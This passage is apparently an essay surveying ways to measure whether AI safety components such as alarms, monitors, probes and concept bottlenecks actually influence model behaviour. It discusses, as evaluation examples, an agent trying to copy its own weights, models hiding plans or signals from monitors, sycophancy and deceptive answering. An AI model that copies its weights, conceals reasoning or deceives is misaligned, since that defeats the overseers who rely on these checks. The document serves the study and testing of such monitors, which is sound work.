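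Effects can also cancel. Schamberg and colleagues use the example of a birth control pill that may raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects balanced exactly, the total effect would be zero although each route had an effect. Causal strength cannot represent this if the total effect is measured as the joint strength of all the arrows involved, because the last postulate implies that the joint strength is positive whenever any single arrow has positive strength. Schamberg and colleagues therefore consider causal strength unsuitable for total effects, which doesn't rule out using it for single connections.

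They also proved how the measures are related. The average of the total effect over all prompts is the information flow from X to O. A third effect, the controlled direct effect, compares prompts while the experimenter holds the component at a fixed state s. In a graph with only X, S and O, its average is the information flow along the bypass if one weights prompts and states as though they were independent, and the causal strength of the bypass if one weights each pair by how often it occurs. The dispute about the right measure of a direct connection is therefore partly about how to average the same quantities.

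### Causal entropy and causal information gain

Mutual information is both a KL divergence and a reduction in entropy. Ay and Polani generalized the divergence. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, generalized the reduction in entropy instead. Causal entropy is the average uncertainty about O that remains after someone sets S, and causal information gain is the difference from the original uncertainty:

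I_c = H(O) − Σ P′(s) H(O | do(s))

The analyst has to choose P′, which is how often to set each value. Simoes and colleagues call this choice the intervention protocol. In their example, an ice-cream shop wants to control its sales. The number of people wearing shorts shares 0.56 bits of information with sales, because both depend on the weather, while advertising shares only 0.41 bits. The causal information gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so a shop using this measure would correctly choose advertising.

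If the protocol uses the natural frequencies, the driving, idle and combined systems score 1, 0 and 0 bits, as they did for information flow with nothing imposed. The backup detector scores 0.5 bits instead of 0.31, because the calculation now starts from the 1 bit of entropy O has in normal use rather than the 0.81 bits it has during the experiment.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) proved in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that this starting point allows the gain to be negative. For example, the gain is −1 bit for the tamper alarm, which is always silent in normal use, and so has zero entropy, but sounds on half of the prompts when S is set by hand. The three also found that it allows a cause to have a larger gain for a distant effect than for the intermediate step through which it acts, which is impossible for mutual information in a simple chain.

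More seriously for safety work, entropy does not depend on which outcome became more likely. Schamberg and colleagues give an example that can be applied to an alarm. Suppose a model refuses 20% of all requests, and 80% of requests when the alarm is on. The two distributions have equal entropies, although the KL divergence between them is 1.2 bits. Under a protocol that always turns the alarm on, the causal information gain would be zero even though refusals had quadrupled. A gain of zero is therefore poor evidence that a component has no effect, although Simoes and colleagues showed that a nonzero gain does prove that S affects O.

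### Safeguards that rarely act

Many safeguards do nothing most of the time. Suppose an alarm fires on 1% of inputs, and the system stops if and only if the alarm fires. The alarm completely determines whether the system stops, but its information flow and causal strength both equal its entropy, which is only 0.08 bits, as it was for outputs that are unsafe 1% of the time.

A detector of rude language that fires on half of all inputs and raises the chance of a stop from one third to two thirds would also have an information flow of 0.08 bits. Ranking components by average influence would therefore give the same rank to a component that acts as an emergency brake and one that only mildly biases the model toward stopping.

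Schamberg and colleagues describe the same problem with a lottery. Winning has a large effect on a person's spending, but the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero because almost nobody wins. They avoid this averaging by measuring the effect of each specific value. When the alarm fires, its total effect on the output is log(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits, and when it is silent, the effect is 0.01 bits. The first number reflects the large change in output when the alarm fires, but it also depends on how rarely the alarm fires. If the same alarm fired on one input in a million, the effect of firing would rise to 19.9 bits, even though the connection between alarm and brake would be the same.

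Channel capacity removes this dependence. It is the largest information flow that any choice of frequencies for S could produce:

capacity = max over Q of I(S→O), with S set according to Q

For the alarm, the maximum is 1 bit, reached by turning it on in half of the trials, whether it normally fires on 1% of inputs, on one in a million or never. For the rude-language detector, the capacity is only 0.08 bits. In Janzing and colleagues' terms, mutual information measures factual influence and channel capacity measures potential influence. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues likewise argue in *Measuring causal specificity* that how specifically a cause controls its effect is not well defined without a chosen probability distribution over the cause's states.

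Janzing and colleagues preferred mutual information because capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur, so capacity is hard to estimate from sparse data. This is a good reason for someone who has only records, but a much weaker one for a developer, who can trigger an alarm in a test as often as necessary.

Potential influence is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who transports a bank's money. The driver could steal it and so has great potential influence on the bank's revenue, but an economist explaining that revenue would ignore the possibility unless such thefts were reasonably likely. For such explanations, the paper proposes a measure that counts only what a variable adds to what it receives from its own causes. By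 that measure, a perfect detector contributes nothing even if it determines every refusal, because it only passes on information from the prompt. A detector that drives refusals but flips 10% of its readings at random contributes 0.23 bits, all due to its errors. The measure is useful for finding where delays or losses come from, but it would give a safety component a lower score for being more accurate.

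A safety claim is usually about potential influence. For example, the claim "The monitor will stop the agent if it tries to copy its own weights" can be true even if the agent never tries. A measure of average influence shrinks as such attempts become rarer, so it is wrong for testing this claim. It is suited to other questions, such as how much of a model's everyday behavior a component accounts for.

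But a high capacity is not enough to support the claim, because capacity measures only how much the alarm can affect the output. An alarm that never detects anything can still have a capacity of 1 bit, so the developer needs separate evidence that the alarm fires when it should.

Capacity also does not distinguish failures to engage from false activations. Suppose one brake fails to engage in 10% of alarms but never engages without one, while another engages in every alarm but also 10% of the time when there is no alarm. Both have a capacity of 0.76 bits, but the first lets through a tenth of the dangerous actions that the monitor catches, while the second is only a nuisance.

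An average over all inputs can hide a failure on the dangerous ones, where the safeguard is needed. If the alarm controls whether the system stops on the 99% of inputs that are harmless but has no effect on the 1% that are dangerous, the capacity is still 0.96 bits. The experimenter should therefore turn the alarm on and off during dangerous inputs specifically, and report how often the system stops in each case. If there is a backup, the experiment needs a second round with the backup switched off, because while it is on, the system stops either way and the capacity of the first alarm on those inputs is zero.

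## Information that a reader can actually extract

Some safety components work only if someone can read them. A monitor has to recognize when a chain of thought contains a plan to misbehave, and an auditor has to interpret a model's internal state. Shannon's measures put no limit on the reader's computing power, so they cannot be used to tell whether a real reader could do this.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent to illustrate the problem. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since someone with enough computing power could decrypt them. But a reader without the key or that much computing power learns nothing about the plans from them.

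### Usable information

Xu and colleagues define information relative to a predictive family V, which is the set of prediction rules a reader can use. It might contain all linear classifiers, or every version of a language model that further training can produce. Each rule f takes a component's state s, or no input at all, and returns a probability for each value of Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available rule:

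H_V(Y|S) = min over f in V of the average of log( 1 / f[s](y) )

H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the rules receive no input. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

I_V(S→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|S)

The family V must also allow the reader to ignore the input. If a rule in V can output a distribution for some input, V must also contain a rule that outputs that distribution for every input. This ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can change when the two variables are swapped, but the difference reflects which variable is easier to predict from the other and doesn't show which one is the cause.

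Suppose one layer of a network holds two independent fair bits, A and B, and a request is harmful exactly when they differ. Let Y be whether the request is harmful. Together the bits determine Y, so they share 1 bit of information with it. But a linear classifier can do no better than assign a probability of one half to every request, so the usable information for linear readers is 0. If the next layer computes A xor B and stores the result in a single unit, a linear classifier can read Y perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

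The data processing inequality, I(t(S);Y) ≤ I(S;Y) for any function t, means that the second layer cannot have more Shannon mutual information with Y than the first. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information.

Usable information is better suited to activations than Shannon's mutual information. By Shannon's measure, the raw text of a prompt contains at least as much information about harm as any layer that processes it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that if every sentence were given its own arbitrary number, those numbers would have the same mutual information with any property as a language model's representations of the sentences. Usable information can show at which layer a concept becomes easy to read. Anwar and colleagues rely on a similar distinction when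 they split a monitor's errors into an information gap and an elicitation error.

Hewitt and colleagues also introduced a conditional form, which measures what S adds for a reader who already has a baseline B:

I_V(S→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,S)

Researchers can estimate how much extractable information S adds to B by training one probe on B alone and another on B and S together, then comparing their average log losses. Training separate probes on B and S and subtracting the scores can be misleading. For example, suppose B is the word itself and S is a representation that records the word's part of speech only when the word leaves it ambiguous, as with "run". A probe on S would score worse than a probe on B, even though S contains exactly the information that B lacks.

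In the language model ELMo, information about parts of speech appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next when measured by simple subtraction. The conditional measure fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, which means that much of the apparent loss was information the input layer already provided. The same method could help with the medical triage probe, which may have learned to recognize who wrote a message. If features of writing style were the baseline, the measure would count only the information about the hazard that the activations added.

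### Scoring written explanations

Researchers have used the conditional form to score written explanations. The language models they studied are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for understanding how the scores behave.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measured how much an explanation adds to a vacuous one that merely restates the question and its answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained two copies of an open model, T5 Large, to predict the answer o. The copy g′ reads only the vacuous explanation b, while g also reads the real explanation z:

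REV = log g[z,b](o) − log g′[b](o)

A positive score means the explanation adds support for the answer, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely. Human-written explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, but only 0.08 on e-SNLI, where most of them follow a template such as "A implies B". For about 80% of 250 explanations written by GPT-3, the sign of the score matched human judgments of whether the explanation supported the answer. A high score did not mean the answer was right. Google's LaMDA answered fewer commonsense questions correctly than GPT-3 (59% versus 77%), but its explanations had a higher average score (0.99 versus 0.92).

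REV's weakness is its baseline. Since b already contains the answer, g′ may be able to predict the answer from b alone, which leaves nothing for z to add. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the question as the baseline instead. An explanation can then score well just by revealing the answer, so RORA tries to make the reader ignore such leaks. It first trains a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and treats the words that model relies on most as suspected leaks. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The reader then trains on all the versions with a penalty that favors rules that work equally well on each, so the rewritten words are of little use to it.

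They tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, with human-written facts and with explanations that deliberately leaked the answer:

| Explanation | REV | Question as baseline, leaks left in | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
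| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

REV ranked the bare answer above the relevant facts. With the question as baseline and the leaks left in, the bare answer scored 0.673. If the scores use natural logarithms, that is almost 0.693 nats, the full entropy of a balanced true-or-false answer. Only RORA gave the facts about the same score with and without the leak and ranked them above the empty explanations. Its scores for individual explanations also correlated at 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. On ECQA, however, where each question has its own answer options, REV also ranked the leaky explanations below the human-written ones.

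The scores depend heavily on the reader. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the T5 reader with DeBERTa, another language model, the score for the same human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. Whether leaks should count depends on the purpose. A monitor that has to predict a model's behavior benefits from reasoning that plainly states what the model will do, but RORA is designed not to count that kind of signal.

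Neither score shows whether an explanation influenced the answer. The human-written explanations that scored 0.79 on ECQA had no effect on any model's answer. Chen and colleagues also compared models that explained before answering with models that explained afterward. Only explanations written before the answer could have affected it, but they scored lower on all four datasets, for example 0.56 against 0.58 on ECQA and 1.02 against 1.34 on QuaRTz. Human judges agreed with this ranking on ECQA, so REV may well have measured the quality of the explanations correctly. But anyone who used REV to find reasoning that drives behavior would have preferred the explanations written after the answer.

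### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Engineers can also design a model so that its output must depend on something readable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from its input, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts a label, such as the species, from those concepts alone. In the causal graph, S is the set of predicted concepts, and there is no bypass from X to O. But the predicted values can contain information beyond the named concepts, a problem known as leakage.

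*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, with tumor grade as one of its concepts. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model can therefore learn to encode signs of spread in the values it reports for its concepts. A doctor cannot see this signal, and may change it by accident when correcting the tumor grade.

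Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts S provide about the correct label Y beyond the true concepts C:

leakage = I(S;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,S)

Suppose that half of all tumors are aggressive, that half have spread, independently of grade, and that a patient needs chemotherapy if either is true. The model outputs 0.9 for an aggressive tumor and 0.1 for a mild one, and adds 0.05 if it detects spread. A doctor would read both 0.90 and 0.95 as "aggressive". Knowing the true grade leaves no uncertainty about whether a patient with an aggressive tumor needs chemotherapy, but leaves 1 bit for a patient with a mild one, or 0.5 bits on average. The model's output removes this uncertainty because it also shows whether the tumor has spread, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

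Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, but Makonnen and colleagues cite evidence that rounded concepts can still leak a smaller amount of information. For example, the model could report a wrong grade as a signal. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible by definition if the concepts are rounded and the two halves of the model train separately, because training then doesn't reward the half that predicts concepts for sending signals.

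To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict Y from C and another to predict it from C and S, then compare their log losses. This is conditional probing with the true concepts as the baseline, so in practice it measures the leakage that a particular kind of classifier can find.

The researchers tested the leakage estimate on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 input features and 50 or 200 concepts. Some features determined the true concepts, and the rest leaked into both the predicted concepts and the label. The researchers moved features from the leaking group to the group that determined the concepts in 30 steps, which should have lowered the estimate. With XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, the estimate fell fairly consistently. A simple neural network did reasonably well with little noise but became erratic with more. A random forest,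 which averages many decision trees, often gave small estimates that hardly changed with the amount of leakage.

Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity but can happen when a classifier overfits its extra inputs. An auditor who used a random forest might therefore have concluded that a leaking model had no leakage. The tests checked only whether the estimate moved in the right direction, not whether its size was correct. In a preliminary test on concept bottleneck models trained on artificial data, estimated leakage fell as expected when training put more weight on predicting the concepts correctly.

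*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that cannot use anything outside the list will make worse predictions. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it does not help an overseer who needs to know everything the decision was based on.

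Low leakage does not show that a model uses its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on a related score, which measures how much more information about the label the average predicted concept contains than its true value does. The standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523, while a design called ECBM had by far the lowest score, 0.0017, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. To find out whether a model uses its concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga recommends changing them and checking whether the prediction changes as an expert would expect.

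### Information without influence

Usable information comes from records, so it cannot distinguish the driving system from the idle one any better than mutual information can.

The conditional form can be more misleading than Shannon's. Without hidden common causes, a positive I(S;O|X) would be good evidence that S influences O, but a positive I_V(S→O|X) is not. Suppose that the prompt consists of two bits, A and B, that S stores A xor B, and that the model computes A xor B again elsewhere to decide whether to refuse. S has no effect on the refusal, and I(S;O|X) is 0. But a linear reader cannot compute xor, so it cannot predict the refusal from A and B alone. It can predict the refusal perfectly when also given S, so I_V(S→O|X) is 1 bit.

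A 2026 dispute about natural language autoencoders concerned a similar gap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of language models trained at Anthropic. In each pair, a verbalizer turns an activation into a short English text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Both first learn from summaries in which Anthropic's model Claude guesses what a model reading a passage would be thinking about. Further training rewards accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

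This score is closely related to usable information, with the reconstructor as the reader. Xu and colleagues showed that usable information equals the variance explained for linear predictions with errors of a fixed size.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such a score cannot show that a description is true. They imagine a text that describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The part about softening bad news is a claim about what the state does. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction, whether or not the new claim was true.

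*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument with an experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder still captured 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. Even in the normal version, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reconstruction training.

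One likely reason is that the descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for a good reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, captured 67% of the variance. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 captured only 61%, even though its descriptions were much more truthful, with 64% of their claims about themes and 24% of their claims about details correct.

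The best reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to change what a model did. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its state mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

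A second experiment shows that the added activation did more than make the new words more likely. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the resulting difference in the reconstructed activation, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, which is evidence against a private code between the two models.

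Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the evidence comes from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They also suggest a weaker reading of the reward experiment, in which the added activation works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The model's response would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is the belief about rewards that the description implied. This objection is sound, although a safety auditor may care more about what a state does than about whether to call it a belief.

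Šekrst and Geld are less convincing when they say that descriptions of hidden goals or strategic deception cannot be verified in real models because nobody knows the models' true aims. An auditor could run the test they propose on a model whose aims are unknown, provided that the description is specific enough to predict a change in behavior. The auditor would edit a claim about what a state does, steer the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, and compare the model's behavior with what the claim predicts. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the claim remains unverified.

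## Testing internal value representations and monitors by removing or changing them

A developer can switch an external alarm on and off, but can't do the same with a language model's internal representation of harm, because it is spread across the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers usually look for a direction in these lists along which higher values seem to correspond to a stronger representation of harm. They can then change the activation along that direction and see whether the model's behavior changes.

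### Detect, steer and remove

Let h be an activation and w a direction of length 1 that a probe has found. Researchers can test w in three ways:

detect: calculate h·w and check whether it predicts the behavior

steer: replace h with h + λw and check whether the behavior changes

remove: replace h with h − (h·w)w and check whether the behavior changes

Here h·w is how far the activation lies along w, and λ is the strength of the push.

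Steering along a direction shows only that a push can change the model's behavior, while removing the direction tests whether the model relied on what was already there. Suppose the later layers refuse a request when the score v·h is high enough, where h is the activation and v is the direction those layers respond to. If w is the unit direction being tested, steering raises the score by λ(v·w), and removal lowers it by (h·w)(v·w). When w and v barely overlap, with v·w = 0.05, steering with λ = 100 still raises the score by 5. But if activations never lie further than 2 along w, removal changes the score by at most 0.1.

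In Janzing and colleagues' terms, steering measures potential influence and removal measures factual influence. Potential influence was the right measure for an alarm, but a push of 100 puts this detector into a state it never reaches on its own. Steering is more informative if the push stays within the range seen on ordinary prompts. Removal requires prompts where the concept is present, because otherwise there is little to remove.

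How accurately a probe detects a concept inside a model reveals very little about the model's behavior. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) compares four open models that answered politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Probes for political sensitivity were almost equally accurate in all four, at 93.8% to 99.0%. Yet Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%. Frank also found that probes trained on randomly shuffled labels could reach 100% accuracy. These probes fell to chance on a topic category left out of training, where the real probes still scored at least 91%.

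An independent check on open models applied all three tests to refusal and to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Almost every direction detected the behavior well, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering worked in every case. Removal failed in about half of the eight combinations of model, behavior and method of finding the direction. In one case, removing a refusal direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. One possible reason is that the prompts a model refuses also differ from other prompts in formality or length. A direction fitted to the difference may capture these features, so removing it would have little effect on the signal that the model uses.

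Steering can fail too. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six sizes of the open model Pythia at eight stages of training. Probes read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every size as early as step 1,000 of 143,000. Steering along the same direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. It moved answers the wrong way in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the right way in one. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal, and that a probe can detect a variable accurately without providing a way to control it.

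The second conclusion is better supported than the first, because the representations hardly ever became causal in this experiment. The noise level in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033) was also higher than the largest effect in the study (0.016), so the experiment could easily have missed small effects there. A variable that a probe can read from a barely trained model may also be a superficial feature of the prompt's wording. A replication on two sizes of another model, OLMo 2, counted only as weak support under Xun's own rules, and Xun did not test removal.

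### Amnesic probing

The removal test goes back to *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They reasoned that if a model uses a property, removing that property from its representations should harm its performance. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the direction the probe used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. In the terms of the previous section, this reduces the property's usable information for linear readers to about zero.

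Any large change to an activation can hurt a model's performance, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
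| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the boundary information did not harm BERT's accuracy. Removing the broad part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used it. The evidence that BERT used grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing them took out 738 of its 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step, accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every other property but only to 74%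 for grammatical relations, so removing those had evidently destroyed other information as well.

Whether BERT seems to use a property also depends on the task. In the experiments above, the input included the word BERT had to predict. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing the end-of-phrase information lowered it by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. BERT therefore seems to have made slight use of phrase boundaries when the word was hidden. A safety component could likewise appear to have no effect on easy prompts but affect behavior on hard ones.

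*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full argument as four checks: the model contains the property, removing it lowers performance, removing the same amount of random information lowers performance less, and restoring the property restores performance. The paper also repeats the experiments with erasure methods intended to remove less unrelated information.

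### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction may combine parts that the model uses with parts it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated these parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set. They gave the open model Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to respond incorrectly. Their probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

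They then ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features twice, first by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and then by how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's preference between answering "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give less than one.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists, 13% of the answers changed. Removing 54 such features changed 27%. Removing equally large sets changed only 6% of answers when the features ranked high for the probe alone, and 1% when they were random. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, while removing the shared ones shifted it by only 5%.

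The difference was smaller in a stricter test, which ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. The probe's direction still had an effect as a whole, since removing all of it changed 18% of answers. The researchers also removed the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's reading, based on both how active they were and how well they aligned with the probe, and this changed 17.6% of answers. Removing the 16 best-aligned features changed only 6.1%, because removing a feature has little effect if it is rarely active.

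Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. The features affected the answers, but the results come from one layer of one model and do not show that these features implement deception.

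### How ablation misleads

An ablation can mislead most simply by leaving the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on tasks with a known internal state, such as bracket nesting depth, and removed the direction a probe had found. A new probe trained on the altered activations usually decoded the state as accurately as before. For one model on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal.

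Jiang explains this with an activation that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first copy and the experimenter removes it. If the model also reads the first copy, its performance collapses, although y is still available. If the model reads the second copy, nothing changes. Neither result proves whether the model needs the information. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, even though the new probe read the nesting depth perfectly.

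Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, until linear probes failed. This reduced two larger pretrained models' accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one of them, removing the single probe direction had changed accuracy by only 0.02%. The removals of refusal and sycophancy directions may have failed for the same reason, because a second copy of the signal survived. Even repeated removal eliminates only what a linear probe can detect, so information stored as the XOR of two bits could survive it.

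A language model can also compensate for a disabled part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one layer of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with how much that score falls when the head's output is replaced. For example, if a head contributes 2 points but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.5, later parts of the model have made up the other 1.5. On a million tokens of text, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, though it was imperfect.

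Self-repair differs from the backup system described earlier, in which both detectors are active all the time. In self-repair, the replacement becomes important only after the damage, so an analyst who studies the intact model may not notice it. To find it, the experimenter can remove the component twice, once letting later components respond and once holding them all in their original states. If the output changes only in the second run, the component directly affects the output, but later components compensate for its removal.

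The result also depends on what the experimenter replaces the component with. Suppose a detector's activation is 10 on harmless prompts and 12 on harmful ones, the two kinds are equally common, and the model refuses when the activation exceeds 11.

| Replacement | Activation | Refusals on harmful prompts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None | Later layers have never met this value |
| Mean | 11 | None | The average may be a state that never occurs |
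| Resampled from another prompt | 10 or 12 | Half | It brings in other features of the other prompt |

Replacing the activation with zero deletes the 10 units that are always present along with the 2 that depend on the prompt. Later layers may rely on the constant part, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to harm. Replacing the activation with its mean keeps the constant part and removes only the variation. But here the mean is exactly at the threshold, so a tiny shift could take the model from refusing no prompts to refusing all of them.

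Resampling uses only values that the detector produces. Drawing them from all prompts is the same operation as cutting an arrow in Janzing and colleagues' measure, and the causal strength is 1 bit. With zero or mean replacement, the KL divergence from the original outputs would be infinite, because refusals that were certain become impossible. Resampling therefore seems the best default for measuring influence. But the experimenter has to average over many draws, and a change in behavior may come from the sampled prompt's topic rather than its harmlessness.

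The experimenter has to check for general damage, whatever the replacement. Jiang found that removing more than 32 random directions also began to hurt performance on the bracket task, so comparisons are fair only between sets of equal size. Tiwari and colleagues found that the model still answered "True" or "False" after every removal, which rules out gibberish but not subtler damage to its ability to judge statements.

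### Swapping activations between matched prompts

To keep the topic from interfering, researchers can take the replacement activation from a prompt that is nearly identical. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differ in only a few words. They ran six open models on the harmful prompt but gave one component M the activation it had on the harmless one. This measures a natural indirect effect, with a matched prompt in place of a random one. Their formula is:

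indirect effect of M = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_swapped − P_harmless|

Each term sums the absolute differences in probability over all possible next tokens. For example, suppose a model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 on the harmful prompt and 0.1 on the harmless one, and the swap lowers the 0.9 to 0.5. If refusal and compliance are the only possible openings, the distance is 1.6 before the swap and 0.8 after it, so the indirect effect is 0.8.

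Ganguli and Moraffah found positive effects mainly in the late layers. Within those layers, the effects appeared in the feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the text separately, rather than in the attention heads. They conclude that these blocks cause harmful output and that a sparse set of neurons acts as a gate.

The evidence does not support this conclusion well. A positive effect means that a component carries some of the difference between the two prompts. If the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, that component may be responsible for the refusal. The results for whole layers are also hard to reconcile with the method. Later layers get all their information about the prompt from the layer before, so replacing all the activations that leave any layer should make the output match the harmless run exactly. Yet the effects were close to zero in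 the middle layers and negative in the last one. Swapping small groups of neurons had effects of only about 0.0001, which could just as well mean that many neurons jointly produce the behavior.

The experimenter can also do the reverse swap, inserting an activation from the harmful prompt into a run on the harmless one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains that removal tests whether information is causally relevant, while insertion tests whether it is sufficient for the behavior. The two tests can give different results. In the backup system, removing one detector has no effect on a harmful prompt, but inserting its activation from that prompt into a harmless run causes a refusal. If a refusal required both detectors, removing one would prevent it, but inserting the activation of only one would have no effect. A component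 should count as idle only if neither experiment changes the output.

### A safety bit that can be set by hand

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by building the component so that they can set it directly. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a safety bit halfway through the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. A value of 1 means that the request is safe and the model should help, and 0 means that it should refuse. They first trained a classifier to set the bit from the prompt. Then they trained the upper layers on pairs of examples with the same prompt, with a helpful answer when the bit was 1 and a refusal when it was 0, so that the model had to use the bit to determine which answer to give.

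They tested the bit on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which many of the safe ones look dangerous. In two conditions they fixed the bit by hand, and in a third the classifier set it:

| Condition | Helped with safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit fixed at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set by the classifier | about 32% | 99.5% |

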